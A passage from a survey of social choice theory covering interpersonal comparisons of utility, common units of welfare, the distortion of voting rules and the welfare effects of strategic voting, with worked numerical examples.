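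Baccelli also thinks the choice between comparable utilities and relaxed independence leaves out a possibility. Each person's utility could be positive and have a true zero, as weight does, but have its own unit. Theorists call this a ratio scale. We can then multiply people's utilities instead of adding them. In an earlier example, Ann's utility was 2 under x and 3 under y, and Ben's was 9 and 5. The products are 18 for x and 15 for y. If we measure Ben's utility in units a tenth of the size, the products become 180 and 150, and x still wins. The rule has no dictator, respects unanimity, ignores third alternatives and does not assume a common unit.

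It escapes because percentage changes in utility are meaningful when utility has a true zero. Ann's utility rises by 50 per cent in the move from x to y, Ben's falls by about 44 per cent, and the rule compares these changes. The result therefore depends on where the zeros are. If Ben's zero were ten units lower, his utilities would be 19 and 15, the products would be 38 and 45, and y would win. Preferences between lotteries do not determine a zero, so this rule needs information about welfare that neither the Borda count nor relative utilitarianism requires.

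Baccelli concludes from these cases that the claim should be revised to say that an acceptable rule must compare either people's welfare or some other personal data. Fleurbaey and Peter Hammond had dismissed a claim of this kind in 2004 as not very profound, since even choosing a dictator involves comparing something. Baccelli replies that choosing a dictator compares only names, while the revised claim is about comparing what people's preferences or welfare are like.

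The revised claim is correct about conflicts. When Ann prefers x and Ben prefers y, a rule that sometimes follows Ann's preference and sometimes Ben's needs a rate of exchange between them. Baccelli has shown that the various escapes from Arrow's theorem all need such a rate. But the revised claim is much weaker than what Arrow and Sen originally asserted, because equal treatment can fix the rate without any fact about whose welfare is greater. An official who gives Ann's first place and Ben's first place the same number of points need not believe that the two would be equally pleased. Borda gave equal points because he regarded voters as equals, and Maskin derives the rate from conditions that do not mention interpersonal comparisons.

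However, a rate chosen to treat people equally may not be good enough for a planner. Suppose the kindergarten has five children and six alternatives. In each of the first five, a different child dies and the other four get 1,001 toys each. In the sixth, y, nobody dies and each child gets 1,000 toys. If the children care only about themselves, each ranks y fifth, below the four tied alternatives in which another child dies and above the one in which they die themselves. The Borda count gives 6 points for first place, down to 1 for last, and tied alternatives share their points. So y scores 10 and each of the others scores 19, which puts y last even though it is the only alternative in which nobody dies.

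Another rule, which ranks alternatives by their lowest place on anyone's list, might do better because it puts y first. But if each death is replaced with a loss so small that the unlucky child gets 999 toys, the children's rankings stay the same. Any rule that uses only these rankings must therefore put y in the same place whether a child's life or two toys are at stake. Relative utilitarianism ranks y first where a child would die, because y scores nearly 5 and each of the others scores 4. Where the unlucky child gets 999 toys, and each extra toy adds the same vNM utility, it ranks y last, because y scores 2.5 and the others still score 4. The two results differ because relative utilitarianism uses the children's rankings of lotteries as well as outcomes.

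## Where comparable utilities could come from, 1963 to 2026

The Borda count and relative utilitarianism set a rate of exchange between people by treating everyone alike. A planner who wants the rate to reflect how much each child stands to gain or lose needs to compare the children's welfare. Robbins had argued that no test could do this, but since the 1960s economists and philosophers have proposed several sources for such comparisons.

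### Imagining oneself as someone else

People often decide who has the better life by imagining themselves in each person's place. In the 1963 edition of his book, Arrow called this "extended sympathy". It produces judgments such as "being Ann under x is better than being Ben under y". Harsanyi's impartial observer also had to make such judgments. Arrow thought that many everyday judgments about welfare are based on extended sympathy, but he left open whether an adequate theory of social choice could be based on it too.

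Later writers call such judgments *extended preferences*. *Aggregating extended preferences* (Greaves and Lederman 2016) explains why these preferences appeal to people who think that welfare consists in getting what one prefers. From Agnes's and Brandon's ordinary preferences between states of the world, we can work out in which states each is better off, but not whether Agnes is better off than Brandon. If Agnes also prefers being Agnes and eating meat to being Brandon and eating meat, her ranking covers both people's lives, so it compares their levels of welfare. If she ranks lotteries over such lives and obeys the von Neumann–Morgenstern (vNM) axioms, her ranking also provides a common unit.

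Harsanyi expected everyone to have the same extended preferences, in which case one shared ranking would determine who is better off. But well-informed and consistent people can care about different things. Most would prefer an educated life to an otherwise similar uneducated one, though someone might regard education as a curse. We could call that person mistaken only by appealing to a standard of the good life that does not depend on preferences, which the approach was supposed to avoid.

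If people's extended preferences differ, they have to be combined, which raises the aggregation problem again, for lives instead of policies. If three judges' rankings of a monk, a soldier and a film star formed Condorcet's profile, majority voting would rank the monk as better off than the soldier, the soldier as better off than the film star, and the film star as better off than the monk.

The legal scholar Matthew Adler proposed in 2012 that one life is at least as good as another only if everyone's extended preferences rank it at least as high. This avoids cycles, but a single dissenter can block any comparison. Greaves and Lederman argue that people in any medium-sized country will disagree about almost every pair of lives, so under Adler's rule almost no two people's welfare can be compared. They take it as a plain fact, though, that Queen Victoria was better off than an average Roman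 slave.

They prove that many other rules have the same defect. Their theorem assumes only that the rule respects unanimity, satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), makes "better off than" transitive, treats people equally, and allows for enough variety in what people might prefer. The rule may leave some pairs of lives uncompared. Under these assumptions, every person has a veto over every comparison in the range where preferences can vary this much. As in Gibbard's result, the vetoes belong to the members of an oligarchy, and because the rule treats people equally, the oligarchy has to include everyone.

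Equal treatment here still allows Annie's opinion to count for more when we compare two lives she might lead, as long as Ben's opinion gets the same extra weight for his possible lives. Asking people about lotteries does not help either because, as Sen explained in 1970, a rule that satisfies IIA cannot use strengths of preference measured on separate scales. Adler (2016), in *Aggregating Moral Preferences*, reaches a similar result about some philosophers' view that moral facts depend on what a group of idealised advisers would prefer. If those advisers could disagree in any way at all, conditions much like Arrow's leave only a rule that requires unanimity.

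Greaves and Lederman recommend giving up IIA. One common argument for IIA is that it protects elections from dishonest voting, but this does not apply here, because nobody votes on whether Queen Victoria was better off than a slave. They see little point, however, in applying the Borda count to extended preferences. If an alternative's position in a ranking can measure welfare, we could use people's ordinary rankings without asking anyone to imagine being someone else. They suggest looking for a version of the Kemeny rule, which picks the ranking with the fewest disagreements, that works with utilities. They do not construct one, and such a rule would need to weigh one judge's strong opinion against another's weak one, so the original problem of comparing strength of preference between people would recur among the judges. Greaves and Lederman also doubt, for separate reasons, that extended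 preferences can explain comparisons of welfare.

### Making only the easy comparisons

Sen asked in 1970 whether Nero's gain from the burning of Rome outweighed the losses of all the other Romans, a question we can answer without a precise scale. Pivato (2010), in *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, compares Zara, who is healthy and safe along with her family and friends, with Juan, who is suffering in a concentration camp with his. Zara is clearly better off, but if their circumstances were roughly equal, we might have no idea who was better off.

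Sen's own model allowed the rate of exchange between people's utilities to lie anywhere within a range. Take the earlier numbers for Ann (2, 3 and 6 under x, y and z) and Ben (9, 5 and 4), and suppose that one unit for Ann is worth somewhere between half a unit and two units for Ben:

| Change | Ann's gain, in Ben's units | Ben's loss | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| From x to y | 0.5 to 2 | 4 | x is better |
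| From y to z | 1.5 to 6 | 1 | z is better |
| From x to z | 2 to 8 | 5 | Undecided |

Unanimity alone would leave all three pairs undecided, since Ann and Ben disagree about each of them.

Pivato (2009), in *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, shows that some conflicts can be settled without any utilities. He ranks pairs, each consisting of a type of mind and a set of physical circumstances. The ranking must agree with each type's own preferences. And for any type in any circumstances, every other type must have some circumstances in which it would be at least as well off, and some in which it would be no better off. Apart from these two conditions, the ranking can be as incomplete as we like.

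In an example that Pivato adapts from Harsanyi, someone has a spare ticket to a Chopin concert, and both Isolde and Jack want it. Isolde is a pianist who has complained for months that she couldn't get one. Jack doesn't like classical music but would find the concert slightly better than a dull evening at home. They are otherwise about equally well off. The four possible situations, from worst to best, are Isolde without the ticket, Jack without it, Jack with it, and Isolde with it.

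Compare the two outcomes by pairing the people in one with the people in the other:

| If Isolde gets the ticket | If Jack gets the ticket | Who is better off? |
|---|---|---|
| Isolde, with it | Jack, with it | Isolde |
| Jack, without it | Isolde, without it | Jack |

Each person in the first outcome is better off than the person they are paired with in the second, so Isolde should get the ticket. This is the Suppes–Sen principle. It requires these particular comparisons, but not adding up utilities. If we could not tell whether Isolde or Jack would be worse off without the ticket, the principle would not settle who should get it.

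The principle can also fail to rank two outcomes when every comparison of levels is available. Suppose that 51 rich people have welfare of 100 and 49 destitute people have welfare of 1, and that a policy would lower the rich to 99 and raise the poor to 200. Only 49 people would then be at 100 or above, compared with 51 before, so we cannot match each person under the policy with a different person who was no better off before it. The reverse matching fails too. The principle therefore does not rank the policy as better, even though the rich would lose very little and the poor would gain a great deal. Pivato notes that the principle is less decisive than majority voting. He also studies a rule that ranks one outcome above another if each person in it is at least as well off as someone in the other. This rule favours the policy, but when every comparison is available it is the same as maximin,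 which ignores how much anyone above the bottom loses.

It is less clear where the ranking of minds and circumstances comes from. Pivato describes a jury whose members each compare all possible lives. A comparison counts only if every juror accepts it, since even a two-thirds majority could produce a cycle. This is Adler's unanimity rule applied to a smaller group. But one eccentric juror could remove nearly every comparison, so whoever picks the jurors needs some way to recognise a bad judge of welfare.

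Pivato also points out that people compare themselves with their own past and future selves, who may have quite different tastes. A man may remember that he enjoyed the piano less as a teenager than he does now, and someone who starts psychotherapy expects to become a happier person with different wishes. Such cases count against the idea that welfare is never comparable across different sets of preferences. They are weaker evidence that we can compare strangers, because the man is drawing on memories of his own life and has no such memories of another person's life.

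We can understand the gaps in two ways. There may be a fact that nobody knows about whether Zara or an equally fortunate neighbour is better off. Or there may be no such fact, just as in relativity there may be no fact about which of two sufficiently distant events came first. Better evidence could fill the gaps if the fact exists. If it doesn't, nothing could fill them, and a planner who had to choose would need some other basis.

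### Welfare as a quantity

Nebel instead starts by asking what we compare when we compare welfare. How good Ann's life is for her is not a number, and neither is her mass. If such quantities were numbers, we could ask whether her mass was greater than her height. A theorist should therefore begin by specifying whether degrees of welfare can only be ordered, whether their differences can also be compared, or whether it even makes sense to add the degrees themselves.

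Adding masses is easy to understand because we can put two objects on the same side of a balance. For welfare, Nebel suggests imagining one person living several lives in succession. The sum of two degrees of welfare is then the welfare of a single life that is as good as living both lives in succession. A life is twice as good as another if it is as good as living the other twice. Nebel offers this as one possible interpretation and does not claim that welfare has this structure.

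Once social rules refer to welfare itself, the invariance conditions in Sen's framework become ethical claims that one can reject, and without them more rules are possible. D'Aspremont and Gevers found that if only levels of welfare are comparable, their other conditions leave only leximin and its mirror image, leximax. Nebel describes a rule that first counts how many people are above some fixed level of welfare and uses leximin only to break ties. This rule meets all of d'Aspremont and Gevers's conditions except invariance. It uses only the order of the levels, just as a collector can keep only rocks above a certain hardness without knowing how much harder one rock is than another.

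A related rule avoids comparing people's welfare. It fixes a separate welfare level for each person, counts how many people are above their own level, and breaks ties by following one person's interests, then a second person's, and so on. It has no dictator, so it escapes Arrow's theorem. However, it needs more information than people's rankings, because the planner has to know whether Ann is above her level, and her ranking does not include that. Someone also has to choose the levels. Nebel is right that this need not involve comparing Ann's welfare with Ben's, just as we can say that one object is below the boiling point of water and another weighs more than a kilogram without comparing temperature with weight. But the choice of levels still determines when Ann's interests prevail over Ben's.

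The argument for the utilitarian sum also looks weaker in these terms. Anonymity allows people to exchange levels of welfare, but Ann and Ben cannot exchange levels if only their gains and losses are comparable. Nebel shows that the proof then needs a stronger principle, that only the sizes of gains and losses matter, not who has them. This principle is already close to utilitarianism. If moving from x to y gives Ann a gain and Ben an equal loss, moving back gives Ben the gain and Ann the loss. The principle treats the two moves alike, so society must be indifferent between x and y.

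One could defend the invariance conditions by arguing that nobody could detect a doubling of everyone's welfare, so a rule that responded to it would sometimes rank policies in a way we could never discover. Nebel accepts that this counts somewhat against such rules, but replies that a correct ranking may be partly beyond our knowledge. He adds that physicists can tell which changes are undetectable because they already know the laws of physics, whereas people disagree about the laws of ethics. We might be more confident in a judgment that one policy is better than another than in any general rule, and use that judgment to work out how well off people are.

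Nebel's framework clarifies what a comparison would mean, but a planner who adopts it still has to discover how Ann's welfare compares with Ben's.

### A common unit built from preferences

Luce and Raiffa wrote in 1957 that we seem to have no "outside thing" against which two people could both measure their utilities. Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, propose one derived from preference orders alone.

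Preferences are *quasilinear* when one good always adds utility at the same rate. Suppose a town pays every resident the same yearly dividend and maintains a park. Ann's utility is the dividend in pounds plus six times the square root of the park's area in hectares. Ben's is the dividend plus twice that square root. Raising the dividend by t pounds adds t to both utilities whatever the park's size, so the dividend serves as a *numeraire*, a good in which we can measure the value of other things. Enlarging the park from one hectare to four is worth £6 to Ann and £2 to Ben. If the enlargement cuts the dividend by £5, Ann's utility rises by 1 and Ben's falls by 3.

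Caradonna and Raines generalise this to any transfer that changes one alternative into another by a specified amount. Write φₜ(x) for the alternative we get by adding t units to x. Adding zero units must leave x as it is, and adding s units and then t must have the same effect as adding s + t at once. The transfer is a unit for person i's utility if

uᵢ(φₜ(x)) = uᵢ(x) + t

whenever the transfer is possible. The utilities in a group are comparable if one transfer is a unit for all of them.

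The transfer need not be a physical good. Suppose people rank bundles of bread and wine, and everyone's utility doubles when the amounts of both double. Multiplying both amounts by the same factor then adds the same number to the logarithm of each person's utility, so proportional growth is a common unit for the logarithms.

#### When a common unit exists

For one person, any smooth utility function has a unit of this kind, so the requirement restricts utilities only in a group. If the utilities are smooth and a mild technical condition holds, a common unit exists exactly when, from every alternative, some small change would raise everyone's utility at the same rate. A person's gradient lists how fast their utility rises with each feature of an alternative. Such a change exists exactly when no weighted sum of the gradients equals zero, where the weights add up to 1 and can be negative.

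Two people with the same preferences can fail this test. Suppose Cal agrees with Ann about everything, but we record his utility as the cube of hers. When her utility is 1, a small change in it changes his by about three times as much. When people's interests are too opposed, the test can also fail for every choice of utilities. For example, if the alternatives are all the ways of dividing a fixed 100 pounds among three selfish people, no change benefits everyone, so there is no common unit.

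If the total can grow, the opposite problem arises, because too many utilities pass the test. Suppose Ann and Ben each care only about their own income. A transfer that gives each of them an extra pound makes income the comparable utility, and a planner who adds up incomes is indifferent to inequality. A transfer that raises both incomes by the same percentage makes the logarithm of income the comparable utility, and the planner then wants any given total to be shared equally. Both utilities pass the test, and so does any other pair of smoothly rising functions, one of Ann's income and one of Ben's. The two incomes can change separately, so some transfer will always raise both utilities at the same rate. The theory therefore places no limit on how a planner weighs Robbins's rich man against the poor man.

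It is more restrictive when people rank the same things, such as bundles of goods. In an example from Caradonna and Raines, the richest of three households has twice the income of each of the others and spends 80 per cent of it on the first of two goods. The government can raise the same revenue by taxing either good. Economists often measure welfare by how much a household would have to spend, at fixed reference prices, to be as well off as it is. By that measure, the total loss is about 1.55 from taxing the first good and 1.31 from taxing the second, which favours taxing the second. But these measures have no common unit, while their logarithms share one, proportional growth. Using the logarithms, the total losses are about 0.65 and 0.88, which favours taxing the first good. The results differ because the first sum gives much more weight to a one per cent loss for the richest household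 than for the others, while the second weights all three equally.

#### Why the planner must add

Caradonna and Raines prove that if utilities have a common unit, then given four conditions, the planner must rank alternatives by the sum of utilities. These are welfare independence, strong Pareto, anonymity, and the requirement that the planner use only comparisons of gains and losses. The conditions and most of the proof come from d'Aspremont and Gevers, who assumed that gains and losses were comparable. Caradonna and Raines give a reason to treat them as comparable and check that the result still holds when the rule covers only profiles with a common unit. In the town, the larger park would add 1 to Ann's utility and subtract 3 from Ben's, so the planner should leave the park as it is.

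The argument relies heavily on the fourth condition. A common unit fixes each person's utility only up to an added constant, so it can't be used to determine whether Ann is worse off than Ben. A planner who wants to give priority to the worst off needs comparisons of utility levels from some other source.

#### Several units for the same lotteries

When people have vNM preferences over the same lotteries, different units lead to different well-known rules. One is the *Nash social welfare function*, named after the mathematician John Nash, who used the same formula for bargaining problems in 1950. It multiplies people's vNM utilities, measured from a bad outcome that counts as zero for everyone, so changing the unit of one person's utility doesn't change the social ordering. Mamoru Kaneko and Kenjiro Nakamura gave axioms for the rule in 1979.

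Suppose that Ann and Ben will both receive the same prize, which is £0, £25 or £100. Ann's utilities for the prizes are 0, 0.5 and 1, and Ben's are 0, 0.25 and 1. They can have £25 each for certain or a 36 per cent chance of £100 each. Three possible units give these results:

| Adding a unit means | Resulting rule | £25 for certain | 36% chance of £100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving probability from £0 to £100 | Relative utilitarianism | 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75 | 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72 |
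| Moving probability from £0 to £25 | Harsanyi's sum, with weights 2 and 4 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 0.72 + 1.44 = 2.16 |
| Multiplying the chances of both prizes above £0 | Nash product | 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125 | 0.36 × 0.36 ≈ 0.130 |

The second row doubles Ann's numbers and quadruples Ben's because moving probability from £0 to £25 raises her utility twice as fast as his, and these weights make both rise at the same rate. In the third row, the transfer multiplies both utilities by the same factor and so adds the same amount to their logarithms. Ranking by the sum of the logarithms is the same as ranking by the product of the utilities. The certain £25 ranks higher under the first unit, and the gamble ranks higher under the other two.

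Caradonna and Raines prove that if a group's preferences are varied enough, every common unit leads to a weighted sum, a Nash product or a combination of the two. One such combination adds a constant to each person's utility before multiplying. With a constant of 0.1, the gamble still scores higher (0.2116 against 0.21), but with a constant of 1, the certain £25 does (1.875 against about 1.85).

This gives Harsanyi's defenders a new answer to Weymark, who had objected that nothing requires us to represent people's preferences by vNM utilities. The squares of everyone's utilities would represent the same preferences, but in a sufficiently varied group they would have no common unit. Sen's objection that vNM utility may not be welfare remains unanswered. Caradonna and Raines say that their utilities need not reflect what anyone feels, and claim only that a planner can consistently treat them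 as having a common unit. When several units are available, they add, choosing one requires further economic or ethical considerations.

A planner in Pearce's kindergarten could measure gains and losses in toys, provided that giving every child the same number of extra toys never changed how any child ranked two options. Each of the first four children would gain one toy from x. The fifth child's loss would be the number of extra toys needed to make her accept x. That number could be far more than four, and the planner would then choose y. But suppose her illness had dulled all her pleasures equally, including the pleasure of being alive. She would still make the same trades between toys and treatment, so the planner would record the same loss even though she had less pleasure to lose.

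## Measuring what rankings lose, 2006 to 2026

A planner who knows only that four children prefer x and one prefers y cannot tell how much total utility the children would lose from a wrong choice. Since 2006, computer scientists have studied how large that loss can be. They assume that each voter has hidden utilities, that we could add different people's utilities together if we knew them, and that a ballot reveals only how the voter ranks the options.

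Ariel Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein began this work with a measure called *distortion*. *Computational Aspects of Distortion* (Ebadian, Latifian and colleagues, 2026) defines a voting rule's distortion as the largest possible ratio of the best candidate's total utility to the winner's, across all sets of ballots and all utilities that fit them. A rule with a distortion of 1 always elects the candidate with the highest total utility. If the distortion is 4, the winner may provide only a quarter of the utility that the best candidate would have.

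The ratio is useful only if each voter's utilities are limited. Otherwise, if 99 voters prefer A and one prefers B, that voter's utility for B could be a million. Ge, Kehne and Vorobeychik (2026) note in *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* that without such a limit, no deterministic rule (one that leaves nothing to chance) has finite distortion. Researchers usually assume that each voter's utilities are never negative and add up to 1.

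Suppose 100 voters choose between A and B. Fifty-one slightly prefer A and get almost equal utility, about 0.5, from each candidate, while the other 49 get 1 from B and nothing from A. Majority rule elects A, whose total utility is 25.5, although B's is 25.5 + 49 = 74.5, about 2.9 times as much. Electing B would be no safer, because the same ballots fit the opposite case, in which the 51 care only for A and the 49 barely care. As a large electorate approaches an even split, the worst ratio for majority rule approaches 3. The worst ratio is much lower when the vote is lopsided. If 90 voters prefer A and ten prefer B, it cannot exceed 55 to 45, or about 1.2.

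### More candidates, larger losses

Suppose 90 voters choose among ten candidates. The voters form nine groups of ten, each group ranks a different candidate first, and everyone ranks the tenth candidate, J, second. The Borda count elects J if the voters spread the other candidates evenly over the lower places. The *Copeland rule*, which elects whoever wins the most pairwise contests, also elects J, who beats each of the others by 80 votes to 10. But if voters care only about their first choices, J's total utility is zero, and the ratio of the best candidate's total to J's is infinite.

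A rule that elects someone else can also do badly. Suppose it elects A, whom ten voters rank first. Those ten might get 0.1 from every candidate, while each of the other 80 voters gets 0.5 from their favourite, 0.5 from J and nothing from A. A's total is then 1 and J's is 41.

The same construction works for any number of candidates m. Ghasemi, Seddighin and Seddighin's *Distortion in Online Voting* (2026) reports that the distortion of every deterministic rule grows at least in proportion to m², and that plurality's grows no faster. The plurality winner has at least 1/m of the first places, and each of those voters gets at least 1/m from their favourite. The winner's total is therefore at least the number of voters divided by m², and no candidate's total can exceed the number of voters. With ten candidates, plurality's distortion is at most 100 while the Borda count's is infinite, which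 is awkward because plurality ignores most of what is on the ballots.

Choosing at random limits the loss if we judge a rule by its expected total utility. In the election with 51 and 49 voters, a fair coin gives an expected total of 50, and B's 74.5 is only about 1.5 times that. The lowest distortion a randomized rule can achieve grows in proportion to the square root of m.

An example with 100 voters and 100 candidates shows why it must grow at all. The voters form ten groups of ten, and each group ranks a different candidate first. Any lottery gives at least one of those ten candidates a chance of 1/10 or less. That candidate's supporters might get 1 from their favorite and 0 from everyone else, while the other 90 voters get 0.01 from every candidate. The candidate's total is then 10.9, and every other candidate's is 0.9. The lottery's expected total is at most 1.9, so the best total is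 at least 5.7 times as large.

Growth rates are a poor guide when there are only a few candidates, so Ebadian and colleagues calculated exact values. They first proved that a worst case always exists in which each voter divides their utility equally among some number of top choices and gets nothing from the rest, as in the examples above. This leaves few enough cases for a computer to search. They compared rules that give points for each place, as the Borda count does, and either elect the highest scorer or use the points as lottery tickets:

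| Candidates | Best points rule, highest score wins | Best points rule, points as lottery tickets | Least possible for any rule using chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 5.5 | 1.87 | at least 1.83 |
| 4 | 8.33 | 2.19 | at least 2.09 |
| 5 | 11.42 | 2.47 | at least 2.30 |

Comparing exact distortion values instead of growth rates can also change which rule looks best. For two to five candidates, giving scores of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on for successive places has a lower distortion than the lottery rule with the best growth rate. All the lottery figures are averages, so a single draw can still elect a candidate whom almost everyone dislikes. Many voters would refuse to choose a president by lottery.

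Ge and colleagues apply distortion to language models trained on people's comparisons of responses. There are too many possible responses for limits based on m to be useful, so the researchers base theirs on the number of features needed to describe a response.

### Costs as distances

We can also limit how much voters care by placing voters and candidates in a space, such as a line from left to right, and measuring how bad an outcome is for a voter by their distance from the winner. Distortion is then the winner's total distance from the voters divided by the smallest total for any candidate. Suppose A and B are two miles apart, 51 voters stand almost exactly midway, slightly nearer to A, and 49 stand at B. A wins by majority with a total distance of about 51 + 98 = 149 miles, while B's total is about 51 miles, so the distortion is again about 2.9.

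The ratio of A's total distance from the voters to B's cannot exceed 3 if at least half the voters prefer A. Let n be the number of voters and d the distance between A and B. Each voter who prefers B is at most d farther from A than from B, and the other voters are no farther from A than from B, so A's total exceeds B's by at most nd/2. Every voter who prefers A is at least d/2 away from B, so B's total is at least nd/4. The excess is therefore at most twice B's total.

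This argument works for any number of candidates, as long as the winner beats or ties with every other candidate in pairwise votes. Researchers took longer to find a good rule for cases where the majorities form a cycle and no candidate does this. According to Ghasemi and colleagues, researchers first showed that the Copeland rule guarantees a ratio of 5, then found rules that guarantee 4.236 and finally 3, which is the best possible for a rule that doesn't use chance. The best known guarantee for rules that do use chance is about 2.14, and no rule can do better than about 2.11.

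All these guarantees assume that the rule sees every candidate before choosing. Ghasemi and colleagues study a committee that interviews applicants one at a time. After each interview, it must keep its current choice or switch to the newcomer, and it cannot return to anyone it has rejected. When costs are distances, no deterministic rule can guarantee a ratio below the square root of 13, about 3.6.

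The loss is far greater when utilities sum to 1. Each newcomer may be the favourite of half the current choice's supporters and rank last for everyone else. Whether or not the committee switches, its choice then has half as many supporters as before. With 1,024 voters and 12 candidates, this can continue until the winner is the favourite of a single voter, and the ratio can exceed 8,000. Plurality, applied once to the complete ballots, never gives a ratio above 144.

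### Noisy ballots

The results so far assume that voters report even the slightest preference correctly. Alipour and Goyal (2026), in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, suppose instead that people make mistakes, and make fewer of them when more is at stake. If a voter's utilities for X and Z are u and v, both between 0 and 1, the probability that the voter ranks X above Z is

1 / (1 + e^(−β(u − v))),

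where a higher β means more accurate ballots. If β is 5, voters get a pair the right way round about 99 per cent of the time when the utilities differ by 1, and about 62 per cent of the time when they differ by 0.1.

This reverses the election between A and B. The 51 voters who barely prefer A now split almost evenly, while nearly all the other 49 vote for B. B wins by about 74 votes to 26, very close to the ratio of the two totals, 74.5 to 25.5. Mistakes make the vote count depend on how strongly people feel, although each ballot still contains only a ranking.

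Alipour and Goyal proved in February 2026 that in very large electorates, the distortion of both the Borda count and the Copeland rule is at most β(1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)), however many candidates there are. When β is 5, this bound is about 5.1.

Plurality does much worse because similar candidates split the first-place votes. Suppose that 98 per cent of voters get a utility of 1 from each of 99 similar candidates and 0 from a candidate called A, while the other 2 per cent get 1 from A and 0 from everyone else. If β is 5, each of the 99 gets about 1.0 per cent of the first-place votes and A gets about 1.2 per cent. Plurality therefore elects A, although each of the other candidates has a total utility 49 times as large. The Borda count avoids this because almost all of the 98 per cent rank A below nearly every other candidate.

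The noisy model thus supports the view that using more of each ranking recovers some information about intensity. Maskin reached a similar conclusion by averaging over what an observer doesn't know. But the guarantee weakens as β grows, so it is weakest when voters report their preferences most accurately. The model also uses the same β for everyone, so if Ann fills in her ballot carefully and Ben carelessly, it treats Ben's mistakes as evidence that he cares less. Edgeworth's unit of pleasure rests on a similar assumption.

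### Misreporting as a signal

Gibbard and Satterthwaite showed that under nearly every voting rule, a voter can sometimes get a result she prefers by misreporting her ranking. A dishonest ballot may carry information about how strong her preferences are, because her decision to misreport depends on how much she likes each candidate.

Lehtinen (2007), in *The Borda rule is also intended for dishonest men*, simulated elections with three candidates and 201 voters, running 2,000 elections for each set of assumptions. Voters had random utilities and imprecise information about the candidates' standing. In one version everyone voted honestly, and in the other, voters misreported their rankings if the expected gain was large enough. Lehtinen compared how often the candidate with the highest total utility won in each version.

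That candidate won more often with strategic voting in nearly all the simulations. The exception was when voters misreported their preferences for any expected gain, however small, and the strength of their preferences was nearly unrelated to which candidates they preferred. About 60 per cent of voters misreported when any gain was enough, compared with 10 to 12 per cent under the assumption that Lehtinen considers most realistic.

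The reason is that voters are reluctant to harm a candidate they like. Suppose a voter is considering ranking her second choice last to help her favourite. She thinks her favourite has a 70 per cent chance of outscoring her second choice and an 80 per cent chance of outscoring her third, and that her second choice has a 70 per cent chance of outscoring her third. If her utilities for the three are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, Lehtinen's formula gives her a net expected gain of about 0.20. If her utility for the second choice is 0.8 instead, the gain is only about 0.01. A candidate whom many voters like nearly as much as their favourite therefore loses few points this way, and also gains points from voters who have given up on their favourite.

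Lehtinen (2008) found in *The welfare consequences of strategic behaviour under approval and plurality voting* that strategic voting also helps under plurality. The benefit was smaller when voters knew only how many voters would rank each candidate first, because some then abandoned the best candidate, wrongly believing it could not win. Approval voting did well whether or not voters were strategic. In *The welfare consequences of strategic voting in two commonly used parliamentary agendas* (2007), strategic voting raised average utility under a wide range of assumptions.

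These results are about frequencies, so they don't contradict the earlier example, where one voter's lie reduced the total by 2. The simulated voters also did not anticipate one another's strategies. More importantly, strategic voting under the Borda count made a candidate who beats every other in pairwise votes less likely to win. Anyone who thinks only the number of people on each side should count would read the same simulations as evidence against strategic voting.

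### Against judging rules by axioms

Arrow's approach to choosing a rule is to list desirable conditions and check which rules meet them. In *A welfarist critique of social choice theory* (2015), Lehtinen objects that these checks assume honest ballots. A rule that meets a condition when ballots are honest may violate it when voters act strategically.

An example concerns *monotonicity*, the condition that a candidate should not be harmed by rising in someone's ranking. Eleven voters have these preferences:

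| Number of voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | A | B | C |
| 4 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |
| 1 | C | B | A |

If voters are honest, a runoff between the two candidates with the most first places breaks the condition. A is eliminated, and B beats C by 7 to 4. If the last voter comes to prefer B to C, A and C tie for the fewest first places. If A survives the tie, A beats B by 6 to 5, so the added support makes B lose. But a voter who foresaw this would still rank C first, and B would win.

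The Borda count meets the condition when ballots are honest. With 2, 1 and 0 points for the three places, B and C tie on 12. If one of the four voters in the second row moves C above B, C wins by 13 to 11. The three voters in the first row like B nearly as much as A and dislike C, so they now have a stronger reason to rank B first. If they do, B wins by 14 to 13, and the extra support for C has led to its defeat.

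Lehtinen concludes that strategic voting can make every voting rule violate any condition that distinguishes the common rules. He has no general proof and challenges other theorists to find an exception. He exempts conditions such as equal treatment of voters, which strategic voting cannot violate. He also argued in an earlier article with the same title (2011) that strategic voting undermines the usual defences of independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). Even if a rule uses only pairwise votes, the strength of voters' preferences still affects the result through how they vote. He proposes that theorists instead define the best candidate as the one with the highest total utility and measure how often each rule elects that candidate.

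This is a good reason not to choose an electoral system from a list of axioms alone. But two rules that can both break a condition may not break it equally often, and a town might reasonably prefer the one that breaks it less often. The argument also doesn't affect a planner who already knows people's true rankings, since nobody is casting a strategic ballot, though Arrow's theorem still applies to that planner.

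### What the normalisation assumes

Robbins would have objected to comparing utilities across voters, the first step in all this work. If nobody can establish how one person's satisfaction compares with another's, the totals of 25.5 and 74.5 have no scientific basis. Scaling each voter's utilities to sum to 1 lets us add them together, but it doesn't show that the voters have equal amounts at stake. The philosopher James Griffin, whom Lehtinen quotes, denied that people all reach "the same peaks and valleys".

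Defenders can answer that normalisation is an ethical rule, not a claim about people's feelings. Ge and colleagues suggest that it gives voters equal influence, and Lehtinen justifies similar scales by the principle of one person, one vote. He would let one voter's utility count more than another's, but no more than twice as much. He also applies the same utilities to every voting rule he compares, so his choice of scale does not obviously favour any of them. He reports that the benefit of strategic voting remained when he varied the scales.

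In another of Lehtinen's examples, one voter gets 2 from x and 0.5 from y, while two others each get 0.5 from y and nothing from x. The totals are 2 for x and 1.5 for y, yet many people would choose y. He takes this as a reason to limit how far voters' scales may differ. But if the figures measured comparable welfare, reducing the first voter's 2 would mean that we were no longer adding up welfare. The ethical defence is coherent, but under it distortion measures how far a rule falls short of an ideal of equal influence, which may differ from how much welfare the rule loses.

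Equal influence also does not determine which normalisation to use. In Pearce's kindergarten, each of the first four children gets almost the same utility from 1,001 toys (option x) as from 1,000 (option y). If each child's utilities sum to 1, and the fifth child gets no utility from x, the totals are about 2 for x and 3 for y. Relative utilitarianism, applied to these two options alone, favours x by 4 to 1. Both methods treat the children alike, but only the first favours y, the option in which the fifth child lives.

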